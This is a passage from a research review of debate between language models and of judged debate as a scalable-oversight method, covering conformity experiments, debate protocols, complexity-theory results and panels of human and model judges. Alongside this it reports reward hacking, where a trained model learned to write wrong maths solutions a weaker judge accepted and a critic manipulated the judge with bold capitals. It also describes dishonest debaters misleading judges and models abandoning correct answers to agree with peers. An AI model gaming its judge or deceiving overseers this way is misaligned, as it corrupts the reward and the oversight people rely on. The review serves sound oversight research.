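When their first answer was hidden, all four models still represented the original step while stating the majority's answer. A model can work out "Spain" from the question alone, so this does not show that the models privately believed their first answer. Ni and Zou also strengthened the internal signal for the original step. This brought back the original answer in up to 41% of attempts with Qwen3.5-4B and 19% with Qwen3.6-27B, compared with 8% and 9% when they strengthened the signal for an unrelated entity. It had no effect on Gemma or Llama.

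In free debates between three copies of a model, the stated majority answer after one exchange was, for every model, at least as accurate as a vote based on these internal signals. The stated majority was right 71–81% of the time, depending on the model.

The rates of giving in are also specific to this setup, in which the peers repeated one sentence without giving reasons and the questions covered only facts that the model knew. Adding peers did not always make a model give in more often. Gemma gave in to three peers 25% of the time but to five only 8%. The change from 8% to 89% in Qwen3.5-4B is the most useful result for designers, because whether a model can see its own first answer may matter more than how many peers oppose it.

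### When weaker models mislead stronger ones

Copies of one model have similar abilities, so they cannot show what happens when a strong model reads a weaker model's answers. *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (Wynn, Satija and Hadfield, 2025) tested ten groups of three models, using different combinations of GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. GPT-4o-mini was the strongest and Mistral the weakest. Each group voted on its members' separate answers, debated, and voted again.

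Debate made all ten groups less accurate on common-sense questions, seven on MMLU (a test of general knowledge), and four on grade-school maths. The group with two copies of Llama and one of Mistral lost about seven to eight points on every test. The group with one of each model gained on maths and general knowledge, but its 63.4% on general knowledge was still below the 82.6% that GPT-4o-mini reached alone.

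One maths question was how much more likely a die is to show a number above 3 than to show two even numbers in a row. GPT-4o-mini correctly calculated 50% − 25% = 25%. After reading the other responses, it changed the chance of a second even number from one-half to one-third and answered 33.33%. Checking the multiplication with a calculator would not have caught this error, because the mistake was in the assumed probability.

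Across the runs, models changed right answers to wrong ones more often than the reverse. Wynn and colleagues suggest that training models to please users makes them too ready to agree, but they did not test this. They also had no reflection control, so some models might have abandoned their answers without reading any others, as many of GPT-4o's copies did in the experiment by Hao and colleagues. The evidence that group accuracy fell is stronger, because it compares votes before and after the full procedure and does not depend on why the models changed their answers.

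### Debate without a checkable answer

Researchers can't count corrections on questions of policy or values, so they often treat agreement as the result. Qian (2026), in *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, measured what models said about their agreement separately from the options they chose. The study used 50 questions from international opinion surveys and five recent models, including three versions of GPT-5.6. The models first answered separately, then debated in groups of two or three with instructions to be friendly, neutral or hostile.

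The tone of the instructions strongly affected what the models said, but they rarely changed their choices. They reported strong agreement with a peer's message in 71–96% of replies under friendly instructions, but only 10–19% under hostile ones. Members of two-model groups switched options in about 4–5% of turns, and 92.2–96.6% of the final choices in groups of either size matched the initial ones.

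This stability may be due to the models having little to argue about rather than to resistance to persuasion. Even under neutral instructions, they strongly agreed with 65–92% of the messages they answered. Qian therefore privately instructed some models to oppose their partner. The partners then disagreed much more often in their replies but changed their choice in only 7.7% of cases, compared with 6.4% in the ordinary debates.

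Batra and colleagues got a very different result on similar questions. For Qwen3.5-9B, debate raised unanimity by 37 points on moral trade-offs and 34 points on public policy, the largest increases of any category. The two studies differ in models, prompts and answer options, so it is unclear which difference explains the contrasting results. Together they show that neither convergence nor stability is a general property of model debate.

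Qian's measurements also suggest that giving a first answer can make a model more committed to it. Before Qwen3.8-27B answered, it assigned an average probability of 46% to the option it would later choose. Once its own answer was in the discussion, the average was 93%. Some of that rise may reflect the reasons the model had written down rather than commitment to the choice, but it also fits the evidence that models favour text labelled as their own. An isolated round may therefore make a model's opinion harder to change, as well as recording it.

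Different models can also converge when the task is subjective. In *Emergent Convergence in Multi-Agent LLM Annotation*, Parfenova, Denzler and Pfeffer (2025) had groups of up to five models write short labels for the themes of online comments, then discuss them in turn. With the most formal instructions, the overlap in wording between five models' final labels was 0.62 after one round and 0.71 after five, on a scale where 1 means identical. The models also used more confident language as the discussion went on. The study had no reflection control, so it is unclear how much of these changes came from reading peers. A shared label may be clearer than five different ones, or it may have lost something important.

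Pitre, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *A Diagnostic Study of Multi-Agent LLMs for Real-World Debates*, propose judging such debates by how they unfold. One of their measures, influence asymmetry, is based on how often other agents move towards each agent's previous position. If agents move towards A's position eight times and towards B's and C's once each, with equally good reasoning behind every move, the shares of influence are 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. The asymmetry is then 0.42, on a scale from 0 (equal influence) to 1 (all influence with one agent). Another measure, balance, is low when most of the convergence happens in a single round.

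These measures matched human preferences between debates better than consensus or a model judge's score did. But an agent scores higher on responsiveness when it moves towards the rest of the group, even if it is only conforming. Pitre and colleagues try to exclude unjustified moves by having a model score the reasoning behind each one. This safeguard is weak because, as the early-stopping test shows, a model can write a good justification for a switch that did not depend on that justification.

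### Hiding who wrote each answer

The simplest remedy is to remove the labels that show which model wrote each answer. In *When Identity Skews Debate* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025), each model sees all the previous answers but cannot tell which is its own, so it has to weigh them by content alone. The paper also introduces a coefficient that measures how far a model favours its peers over itself. Across several models and benchmarks, models deferred too much to their peers far more often than they held too firmly to their own answers.

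Removing the labels should reduce conformity in a model that defers too much and increase it in a model that favours its own text, as all three did in the label-swapping test. The two findings are hard to reconcile, but they come from different models and measures. In Ni and Zou's study, hiding the first answer made three models give in more often and Llama less often, although their method removed the answer altogether instead of leaving it unlabelled.

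Anonymity does not prevent corrections, because every argument remains visible, but it does not protect a correct minority. In a group of three, a correct model that gives every answer equal weight sees two answers against one, and only the quality of the reasoning can keep it from switching. Designers should therefore test whether a model defers too much before they remove the labels.

### Showing each model fewer answers

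Other remedies limit what each model reads. Estornell and Liu's *Multi-LLM Debate* (2024) proposes removing near-duplicate responses. In its theory, as in Hu and colleagues', a model treats each response as evidence about what the question means. If each response is 1.5 times as likely under a wrong interpretation as under the right one, five responses multiply the odds of the wrong interpretation by 1.5⁵, or 7.6, and ten multiply them by 58. When the responses come from copies of one model, most of that evidence is repeated.

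Estornell and Liu's method, diversity pruning, passes on only the responses that differ most from one another. In tests with eleven responses, passing on five made models less likely to repeat the majority's answer. They prove that when at least half the models share a misconception, pruning makes it less likely to determine the final answer. But pruning can also weaken a correct majority. If four of six models give similar right answers and the other two make different mistakes, keeping the three most different responses leaves one right answer and two wrong ones.

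Estornell and Liu achieved their accuracy gains by combining pruning with two other steps, which select the responses most relevant to the question and rewrite responses to correct misconceptions. With six copies of GPT-3.5, the combination raised accuracy from 74% to 79% on MMLU and from 88% to 93% on arithmetic. They found that some of the steps could do harm when used separately.

In sparse communication, each model reads the answers of only some of the others. If five models are arranged in a ring and each reads only its two neighbours' answers, a persuasive error takes two rounds to reach everyone instead of one. A persuasive correction also takes two rounds, so the delay alone doesn't favour correct answers and only lets different answers coexist for longer.

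Wu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Group Perspective Matters*, tried to learn which connections help. Their system, DEAR, measures how similar the models' conclusions and reasoning are after each round. One small controller then decides which peers each model will read, and another sets the randomness of each model's output. Both learn by trial and error on questions with known answers, while the language models themselves stay unchanged. The table compares average results for Qwen3-8B on four maths tests and four sets of other questions. CortexDebate is an earlier sparse method that relies on the models' confidence:

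| Method | Maths accuracy | Tokens per maths question | Other accuracy | Tokens per other question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 65.2% | 4,500 | 68.2% | 3,000 |
| Full debate | 65.3% | 33,500 | 65.5% | 24,300 |
| CortexDebate | 63.5% | 43,200 | 67.2% | 26,500 |
| DEAR | 72.3% | 10,900 | 73.7% | 7,600 |

Sparse communication based on confidence did not reliably beat full debate, and it did not beat a plain vote on either average. DEAR beat all three by at least five points and cost about a third as much as full debate. With Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, it also beat full debate by roughly 7 to 13 points on average. Accuracy fell when Wu and colleagues made every model read all the others, or none of them, instead of using the trained choice of peers, so the choice itself seems to help.

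The comparison favours DEAR in one respect, because its controllers learned from right answers while the vote and the two other debates in the table did not. A fairer baseline would be a vote tuned on the same training questions, for example by giving more weight to agents that are usually right.

DEAR can also block corrections. If four models agree and one dissents, the similarities look the same whether the four are right or wrong. The controller's input identifies which agent holds which position, so it may learn that some agents are more reliable, but it has no direct evidence about which answer to a new question is right. Its choices depend on how often majorities and particular agents were right in training, and could fail on questions where those patterns reverse. Higher average accuracy shows that the controller helps overall, but not how many good arguments it withheld. To find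 out, researchers could restore each blocked message and count how often the receiving model moved to a right or a wrong answer.

### Scoring the whole history of answers

The last remedy changes only how the organiser chooses an answer from the discussion. Free-MAD, a method that Wu and colleagues discuss, scores the agents' reasoning over the whole debate instead of accepting the final consensus. An answer that had support early on can therefore still win after its supporters have given in. Agents can still correct one another during the discussion, but the scoring rule can reject a correction afterwards. Wu and colleagues object that, without the right answer, the rule cannot distinguish corrections from mistakes when agents change their answers.

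Batra and colleagues found that among Qwen groups that began with a 2–1 split and became unanimous, 76% kept the first majority's answer, and the share was the same for groups that ended up right and groups that ended up wrong. Whether a group had overturned its first majority therefore did not help predict whether its final answer was right. For Gemma, the two shares were almost equal, at 82% and 84%.

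With Llama, 64% of the groups that ended up right had kept the first majority's answer, compared with 80% of those that ended up wrong. Overturning the first majority was therefore a mildly good sign, but a rule that favoured early answers would have treated it as a bad one. An organiser would need to fit such a rule to past questions for each model and check that it beats a simple vote on the first answers.

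## Simultaneous and alternating arguments before a judge

When models debate without a judge, they can talk one another out of right answers. In judged debate, neither side gains by giving in, because each wins only if the judge rejects the other's case. But the judge usually knows less than the debaters and relies on one side to expose the other's mistakes. Whether a debater can expose them depends partly on what it has read before it writes.

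### Fixing the answers before the argument

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) sets out the original rules of judged debate as a training method. Two agents each answer a question, then take turns making short statements. A human decides which agent gave the most true, useful information, and the game is zero-sum. After training, a developer can use the agents' answers without running the debate. The proposal depends on it being harder to lie convincingly than to refute a lie, which Irving and colleagues treat as something to test.

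Debaters can state their answers at the start without choosing them independently. "AI Safety via Debate" gives an example in which Alice recommends a holiday in Alaska and Bob then recommends Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. Bob chose his answer after hearing Alice's, so the two are not independent, but both debaters must defend the answers they gave. If Alice switches to Hawaii, she loses, because she has abandoned Alaska without showing that Alaska beats Bali. This rule keeps the debate short because the judge has to settle only one disputed point instead of comparing every destination.

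Irving and colleagues tested the effect of commitment with pictures of handwritten digits. The judge was an image classifier that saw only four or six pixels of each picture. Two debaters saw the whole picture and took turns revealing pixels. One argued for the true digit and the other tried to mislead the judge, by choosing unrepresentative pixels but never by faking them. In one version, the liar had to name a false digit at the start and won only if the judge rated that digit above the true one. In the other, the liar won if the judge preferred any wrong digit. The honest debater won this often:

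| Pixels revealed | First to move | Liar not committed | Liar committed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Honest debater | 51.0% | 83.8% |
| 4 | Liar | 68.4% | 86.7% |
| 6 | Honest debater | 67.4% | 87.4% |
| 6 | Liar | 81.5% | 90.4% |

When the pixels were chosen at random, the judge was right 48.2% of the time with four pixels and 59.4% with six. Debate with commitment therefore helped the judge a great deal, while debate without it helped much less.

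Commitment also removed most of the advantage of moving second. The honest debater did 14 to 17 percentage points better by moving second without commitment, but the difference was about three points with it. An uncommitted liar can wait to see which wrong digit the revealed pixels resemble, which helps most when the liar moves last.

The experiment is a favourable case for debate because nobody can dispute a pixel's value. Debaters who use language can also make false statements, so the judge needs someone to challenge those statements.

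### Three turn rules for one question

*Writeup: Progress on AI Safety via Debate* (Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, 2020) includes an example about prime numbers that can also be used to compare turn rules. Alice correctly says that there are eight primes up to 20, and Bob says there are nine. We assume that the judge can add and can test whether one number is prime, but has no time to count all the primes, as would be the case if the range went up to a million.

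Suppose first that each side submits one written case without seeing the other's. Bob writes that there are five primes up to 10 and four from 11 to 20. Alice writes that there are four in each half. The judge can see where they disagree but not who is right. Alice cannot prepare a rebuttal, because Bob might put the extra prime anywhere, but Bob cannot tailor his story to her case.

If both debaters write at the same time over several rounds, each sees what the other wrote in earlier rounds. In round two, Alice challenges Bob's count of primes up to 10. In round three, he splits it into three primes up to 5 and two from 6 to 10. She challenges the second figure in round four, he names 7 and 9 in round five, and in round six she asks the judge to test 9. Neither side gains an advantage from the order, but every reply arrives a round late, and nobody can answer the speeches in the last round.

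If Bob speaks first in each round and Alice replies in the same round, they reach the number 9 in three rounds instead of six. But one side now has the last word. If Bob had it, he could end by saying that Alice had missed a prime between 11 and 20, and she would have no chance to respond.

Irving and colleagues saw that speaking order can give one side an advantage and suggested simultaneous statements as one remedy. Another is to hold each debate twice with the order reversed, which doubles the judge's reading. A third is to give the disadvantaged side extra points, as Go does for the second player, but this requires a judge who awards scores instead of only naming a winner.

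### Evidence on the second speaker's advantage

The best-known experiment with language models avoided the problem by using simultaneous rounds. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), two models argued for opposing answers to a question about a science-fiction story that the judge could not read. The debaters could quote the story, and a program marked which quotations were genuine. They wrote three rounds of up to 150 words each. Because model judges tended to favour one position on the page, each judged every debate twice, with the debaters' order swapped.

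In a second version, the judge could comment or ask questions after each round. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) cites the results as showing no gain for either human or model judges. In preliminary tests two years later, Elasky and colleagues also found no significant effect from letting the judge ask questions.

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues compared simultaneous rounds with sequential ones, in which the second speaker also saw the first speaker's latest argument. They found no significant difference in the judges' accuracy and concluded that the asymmetry was unimportant. Cutting the debates from three rounds to one made no significant difference either.

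Average accuracy can hide a bias towards the second speaker. Suppose a judge is right 90% of the time when the correct side speaks second and 70% when it speaks first. If the correct side speaks first half the time, the judge is right 80% of the time overall, the same as a judge with 80% accuracy in both orders. In training, the bias would still reward a debater for speaking second.

In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) found that the second speaker won significantly more often in sequential debates. Four models debated 145 moral dilemmas and other subjective questions, with a weaker model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, as judge. Each debater had three turns of about 200 words.

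The second speaker's advantage may come both from answering the latest argument and from having its text last on the page. Carro and colleagues could separate these effects in the simultaneous debates by swapping the order of the speeches, but not in the sequential ones, where a reply would make no sense before the argument it answers. The questions had no right answers, so the study cannot show that the bias led to wrong verdicts.

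The two studies are compatible, since one measured accuracy and the other measured wins. Together they support using simultaneous rounds when both sides have the same task, because these rounds avoid a possible bias with no measured loss of accuracy. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) used simultaneous rounds for this reason.

### One answer and one critic

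The accuracy figures from 2024 are now mainly of historical interest. In the experiment by Khan and colleagues, human judges were right 88% of the time after debate and 60% without help, and model judges 76% and 48%. Both kinds of judge did worse with consultancy than with debate. In consultancy, a single model argues for an assigned answer that is wrong half the time, and the judge questions it. But the debaters had read the story and the judges had not, so much of the benefit of debate may have come from the passages the debaters quoted. When Kenton, Siegel and colleagues gave weaker judges the same information as the debaters, debate was little or no better than letting the judges answer alone.

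By 2026, researchers were asking whether a critic helps a weaker judge who can see everything. In the proposer–critic debates that Elasky and colleagues ran, the two sides spoke in simultaneous rounds once the critic had taken a position on the solution. The baseline was a version of consultancy in which the proposer defended its own solution and no critic replied. The score below gives equal weight to recognising correct and incorrect solutions, and the last two columns show how often a judge who reached the right verdict had checked the solution itself:

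| Debater and judge | Task | Change in score with a critic | Checked, no critic | Checked, with critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 points | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 points | 88% | 91% |
| Qwen3.5-122B and 35B | Code | +7.3 to +14.0 points | 99% | 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B and 20B | Code | +1.4 points (not significant) | 82% | 31% |
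| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 points (not significant) | 67% | 53% |

The range for the third pair reflects two different prompts for the judge. In the three successful pairs, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge treated the critic's objections as claims to check. The other two critics were no better than their judges at this, and those judges often just summarised what they had read. The successful debates mainly stopped judges from approving wrong solutions, an error that would reward a model in training for bad work.

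Five pairs are too few to establish the cause. *When does debate help a weak judge?*, a June 2026 update by Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, describes the condition as a minimum level of judge ability, but their paper reports that the judge's ability alone did not predict the result.

Further argument after the critic's opening made no measurable difference. In the successful pairs, judges who saw only the solution and the first critique reached the same verdict as judges of the full debate 94–99% of the time. For labelling answers, one separate critique can therefore replace several rounds of debate and uses less compute.

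Training may be different, because debaters can learn to exploit the judge's weaknesses. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) gave early evidence that training for debate can make judges more accurate. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, tested whether debate training also keeps a model honest when a weaker model supplies the reward. They trained a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition-style maths problems, with the weaker Flash Lite as judge. When the model wrote solutions without a critic, its reward kept rising while its accuracy peaked and then fell, because it had learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted.

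With a critic, accuracy stayed near its peak for much longer, and the peak was slightly higher, at 74.7% rather than 72.6%. When an answer key supplied the reward, the peak was 77.3%. With an even weaker judge, the model learned to fool the judge sooner, but letting the proposer rebut the critic made up for this. A rebuttal can therefore be useful in training even if it adds nothing when a judge labels fixed answers.

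The critic in this design has the advantage of speaking second, since it reads the solution before attacking it. In a post with the same title, Brown-Cohen and Kenton accept this because only the proposer's first answer matters after training, and that answer should survive the strongest attack. But the critic also exploited the judge by using bold type and capital letters and insisting that the solution contained a catastrophic flaw. In early runs without a word limit, the critic won almost every debate and the proposer's accuracy collapsed. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this, though they risked cutting some useful explanations short.

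### What a judge could decide in theory

Complexity theory, which classifies problems by the resources needed to solve them, shows how much each turn rule could achieve under ideal conditions. These results assume that the debaters have unlimited computing power and play perfectly. The judge is an algorithm that makes no errors and runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length.

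Working alone, the judge can solve problems in the class P. This extends to NP if one debater can supply a solution for the judge to check, and to the higher class Σ₂P if the other debater can then reply. Irving and colleagues show that if the number of alternating statements can grow polynomially with the question's length, debate can decide every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

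Suppose Bob gives a false count of the primes up to 2²⁰, about a million. He then has to say how many are in each half of that range, and at least one of those counts must be false. Alice picks a false one, Bob splits that half again, and after 20 challenges a single number remains. The judge only has to test whether that number is prime. Rebuttal makes this possible because Alice chooses each challenge after seeing Bob's previous claim.

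If each side submits one written case without seeing the other's, the judge can decide only problems in the class S₂P, which Canetti and, independently, Russell and Sundaram defined in the 1990s. A problem is in S₂P if the side with the right answer always has a case that wins whatever the other side submits. One statement and one reply are enough to decide any such problem, whichever side speaks first. Complexity theorists generally believe S₂P is much smaller than PSPACE, since Alice would need a single case that covers every way Bob could distribute his error.

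This limit comes from having only one exchange, not from writing simultaneously. Over many simultaneous rounds, the judge could recreate an alternating debate by ignoring Alice's speech in the odd rounds and Bob's in the even ones. Simultaneous rounds therefore lose no power in theory, although they may take twice as long.

Separating provers also gives the judge more power. Babai, Fortnow and Lund proved in 1990 that a fast judge who can choose questions at random can decide every problem in NEXP by questioning two provers who cannot communicate. NEXP includes problems whose solutions are far too long for the judge to read. A single prover can adapt each answer to the questions it has heard so far. When two provers are separated, neither knows what the judge has asked the other, so their safest way to stay consistent is to answer from one solution fixed in advance.

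Unlike an isolated round, this method separates provers who share a goal, to check whether their answers match. None of these theorems shows that debate will work with real judges, who make mistakes, or with trained models, which do not play perfectly. For this reason, Irving and colleagues call the theorems analogies.

### Questioning an earlier copy of a debater

Barnes and colleagues found a practical use for separation when they ran debates between people about confusing physics problems. They wanted judges to find the right answer more than 90% of the time after spending at most ten minutes on the debate. In free debates, even capable judges who spent about an hour could not reliably find the right answer. Dishonest debaters avoided questions, steered the discussion away from their weak points and changed what they meant by a word.

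Bob can use an ambiguous word to defend a false count of primes. He says that there are three primes up to 5 and two "between 5 and 10", which makes five up to 10. If "between" includes 5, the second count is right, because 5 and 7 are prime, but he has counted 5 twice. If it excludes 5, he counts nothing twice, but the second range contains only one prime. Bob can wait for Alice's objection and then choose the meaning that defeats it. With harder concepts, the debaters may not have enough space to specify every meaning.

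Cross-examination lets Alice question a copy of Bob from just after he wrote the claim, before he knew which part she would attack. If the copy includes 5, she challenges the addition, and if it excludes 5, she challenges the count. If several copies give different answers, she can show the judge the contradiction. Alice can ask her question about ten times without taking more of the judge's time, because the judge reads only the exchange she chooses to quote.

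Bob must therefore settle the details of his argument in advance or risk contradicting himself. Barnes and colleagues report that this raises the power of debate from PSPACE to NEXP in the idealised setting. Under their rules, both sides also write their arguments simultaneously, and then their objections simultaneously, so neither gains from moving first or last. The debate then focuses on a single disputed objection, which preserves the benefit of rebuttal.

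Developers can create the earlier copy of a language model by running it again with the transcript cut off where the claim was made. For human debaters, the researchers suggested teams of two, in which one member stays out of the room and later answers from the notes available when the claim was made. They had not tested this. They also worried that training might be unstable, because a debater would have to be predictable to its own copies but unpredictable to an opponent that is also a copy.

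Cross-examination does not help when an argument is too large for either debater to understand. Suppose Alice knows that Bob's count of the primes up to 2²⁰ is wrong but cannot tell which half contains the error. If there is one error and she has to guess at each of the 20 steps, her chance of finding it is about one in a million. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem. It arises because the PSPACE result assumes debaters with unlimited computing power. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* drops that assumption, but its protocols solve a narrower class of problems.

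### Who commits to what, and when

In prover–estimator debate, which Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras introduced in 2025, the second debater estimates the probability that each of the first debater's sub-claims is true, and no longer has to find the flaw. Suppose Alice claims that most of 99 published studies support a statistical method. She breaks this into 99 sub-claims, each stating that a particular study is sound and supports the method. Bob gives a probability for each one without knowing which estimate Alice will dispute. Alice then picks one estimate and argues that it is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that sub-claim.

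A confusing argument helps Alice less here. If neither side can tell which studies are unsound, Bob can give them all similar probabilities, and Alice cannot reliably identify a wrong estimate. The protocol works only for stable arguments, in which small errors in the estimates do not change the conclusion.

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) points out that the protocol's guarantee covers only average performance over many questions, not each one. The guarantee also ensures only that Bob has a winning response to each dishonest strategy, and finding that response may require knowing a great deal about the strategy. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou trained language models with this protocol on long reasoning tasks and report misaligned incentives, even though they had matched the rewards to the theory.

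In October 2026, Li and colleagues proposed a protocol for the same class of problems in which Alice commits to more and Bob needs to know less. Alice first states whether each sub-claim is true. Bob can then pick a sub-claim for further debate, or show that her conclusion depends too heavily on small errors, in which case she loses.

Suppose Alice says that 66 of the 99 studies support the method. If her conclusion is false, at most 49 do, so at least 17 of her 66 sub-claims are false. Without knowing where the errors are, Bob can pick one of the 66 at random and have at least a 17/66 chance (about one in four) of finding a false one. If Alice had claimed only 50 supporting studies, a single error could overturn the majority, and a random pick might have just a 1-in-50 chance of finding it. The protocol lets Bob reject such a fragile argument.

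If each sub-claim breaks down further, the debate repeats the process until a human can judge a single statement. If Bob has a one-in-four chance at each of three levels, he reaches a false statement in one debate out of 64. About 293 repeated debates would catch a false conclusion with 99% probability, whereas checking all three levels, with 99 sub-claims each, would cover 970,299 statements. In general, the number of debates grows roughly as ρᵈ, where d is the number of levels and ρ is a measure of how sensitive the conclusion is to errors, here about four.

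Li and colleagues prove that honesty is each side's best strategy on every individual question, whatever the other side does. They also prove that no protocol can do substantially better if it treats human judgment as a black box that it can only query.

The saving depends on the argument being robust. An argument for an exact count of primes is not robust, because the count is right only if the figures for both halves are right, which gives ρ = 2. Numbers up to 2²⁰ need 20 levels of halving, so Bob would need about a million debates if he picked halves at random, and the judge might as well test every number.

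## Separate verdicts and joint deliberation among judges

An isolated round can also help the judges of a debate. Each judge can record an opinion before reading the debate, so the organiser can tell what it changed. If there are several judges, each can also record a verdict before conferring, so the organiser can tell whether conferring helped. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, a 2026 study by Carro, Mester and colleagues, used both steps with 507 people and with panels of language models.

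### Recording an opinion before the debate

The study covered scientific and technological developments that few people know well, such as the history of supersonic airliners. Each judge chose between a true and a false statement, read a debate in which two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each defended one of the statements in simultaneous rounds, and then chose again. About half of the judges started with a correct general belief about the topic, and the rest started with a false one, for example that supersonic airliners never existed.

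Among people who judged alone, accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it. With consultancy, where a single model argued for one of the statements, accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%. The debate group's 16-point gain is visible only because first answers were recorded, since its final accuracy was only slightly better than a coin toss. The first answers also show that the debate group started 10 points below the consultancy group. Final accuracy differed by only 9 points between the groups. The percentages imply groups of 92 and 80 people, and at those sizes chance alone would produce a gap of at least 9 points about a quarter of the time.

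After the debate, some judges answered a different question on the same topic instead of the original one. They were right 58.4% of the time, compared with 50.6% on the original question before the debate. The result was not significantly better than chance, so it is unclear whether people who correct one mistake also correct related ones.

Recording an opinion before reading a debate may also make judges weigh it less evenly, as the calorie experiment by Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel suggests. Every judge in the study by Carro and colleagues answered before reading, so the study cannot show whether this happened. An organiser can avoid this risk by taking the first answers from a separate group of judges, but then cannot see which judges changed their minds.

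### Voting and conferring among people

In one condition, groups of two to four people talked for 3 to 10 minutes after everyone had read the debate and answered a second time. A neutral coordinator ran the conversation, and each person then gave a third answer. In another condition, each person conferred with two language models that argued for opposite statements. Carro and colleagues also calculated how groups would have done if they had voted on their second answers without talking, either equally or with more weight for confident judges. Accuracy was as follows:

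| Procedure | Before the debate | After the debate | After conferring |
|---|---|---|---|
| People conferring, average person | 52.0% | 63.0% | 62.2% |
| Person conferring with two models, average person | 50.5% | 54.3% | 57.1% |
| Majority vote, group's answer | 43.1% | 62.5% | – |
| Vote weighted by confidence, group's answer | 45.8% | 65.3% | – |

Judges were no more accurate on average after conferring with other people. They gave 80 correct answers out of 127 before the conversation and 79 after it. Everyone in a group had read the same debate, so they may have had little new information to give one another, unlike engineers who each know about a different fault.

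Most of the largest gain, the nearly 20 points measured with voting, came from the debate. Individual accuracy rose from about 47% to 61% between the two conditions whose participants were pooled for the votes. Majority voting exaggerates this rise because it makes a group less accurate than its members when they are usually wrong and more accurate when they are usually right. If three people voted and their errors were independent, the majority's accuracy would rise from 46% to 66%.

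The 65.3% for weighted voting and the 62.2% for conferring are also not directly comparable, because voting was scored by group and conferring by individual. A fair test would have the same groups vote before and after they talk. Weighting votes by confidence also helped only slightly, since 47 of the 72 groups were correct with weighting and 45 without it. Still, judges who rated their confidence at 75 or more out of 100 after the debate were right 74% of the time, compared with 61% for all judges.

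### Panels of model judges

The model judges could already answer most of the questions correctly. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5.2 were each right 85% of the time before reading a debate. After reading one, Claude Sonnet 4 fell to 79% and GPT-5.2 rose to 90%. To create disagreement, Carro and colleagues therefore told each judge in a panel to hold either a true or a false general belief about the topic. Judges with true beliefs outnumbered those with false beliefs by one in half of the panels and were outnumbered by one in the other half. If every judge answered according to its assigned belief, a majority vote would be right half the time, which is why many of the results are close to 50%.

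With three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 as judges, the final answer was right 55.3% of the time with weighted voting, 53.8% with a plain vote, and 50.0% on average when the judges conferred without having to agree. When the panel had to reach a consensus, its accuracy fell from 49.0% before the judges conferred to 44.0% afterwards, significantly below the other three procedures. The loss came from panels in which most judges held the true belief, whose accuracy fell from 92.6% to 81.9%. Requiring consensus corrected few of the panels in which most judges held a false belief.

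Conferring helped when panels combined different models. In mixed panels of seven, the average judge improved from 58.3% to 64.3%, while in panels of seven copies of one model it fell from 50.9% to 48.1%. With three judges, the difference between mixed and same-model panels was smaller and could be due to chance. The mixed panels also gave each judge a different demographic persona, so the benefit may not come from the models alone.

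Carro and colleagues did not test voting in mixed panels, so these results do not show that such panels should confer instead of voting. The 58.3% is the average judge's accuracy, and a vote by the same seven judges might already have done better.

### Which judges gave way

Reading the debate strengthened the bias that the judges had been given. In panels of three copies, accuracy rose from 91.2% to 97.1% among judges with a true belief and fell from 10.9% to 3.9% among those with a false one. Conferring then weakened the bias, lowering accuracy to 84.7% in the first group and raising it to 15.3% in the second. This was largely conformity, since 25.1% of judges in the minority changed their answer, compared with 8.2% in the majority. When the panel had to agree, 53.8% of minority judges gave way.

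Conformity would do less harm if mistaken judges gave way more readily than correct ones. The table shows how often judges in the minority switched when they did not have to agree:

| Panel | Correct judge switches to the wrong answer | Mistaken judge switches to the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Three copies of one model | 25.8% | 17.7% |
| Seven copies of one model | 16.5% | 8.6% |
| Three judges, mixed | 18.7% | 25.8% |
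| Seven judges, mixed | 11.1% | 27.8% |

In same-model panels, correct judges yielded more often than mistaken ones, even though they had been more confident. This casts some doubt on the assumption behind judged debate that lies are harder to defend than to refute. In mixed panels, the pattern reversed. This difference is clear with seven judges but could be due to chance with three.

Carro and colleagues instructed judges to answer from an assigned perspective but to revise it if the debate gave them strong enough reasons. A judge that keeps a false belief may therefore be following the first instruction rather than finding the arguments weak. Carro and colleagues acknowledge this conflict, which means that the experiment partly measures how models play a role. Hao and colleagues avoided the problem by studying questions on which copies of a model disagreed without being assigned beliefs,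 although their models had no debate to judge.

### Auditors who read one another's reports

Model judges usually evaluate work from outside. Dellibarda Varela, Sendra-Arranz and colleagues (2026), in *POIROT*, instead had the agents that had carried out a task determine which part of their system had caused a failure. Each agent voted privately and could name several parts, and a program tallied the votes. The study varied what the agents saw before voting:

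- In the first version, each agent saw only its own record of the session.
- In the second, it also wrote a private report on its own conduct and that of its peers.
- In the third, it also read a summary of all the reports, which listed everyone's suspects and the parts that several agents had flagged.
- In the fourth, it could also question the other agents.

The agents came from two systems with faults that the researchers had planted. One was a simulated trading firm with twelve agents, and the other a rehabilitation clinic for children with three. The table gives the percentage of cases in which the tally identified exactly the right parts:

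| System and model | One outside judge | Record only | Own report | All reports | Questioning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trading, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 54 | 83 | 85 | 36 | 67 |
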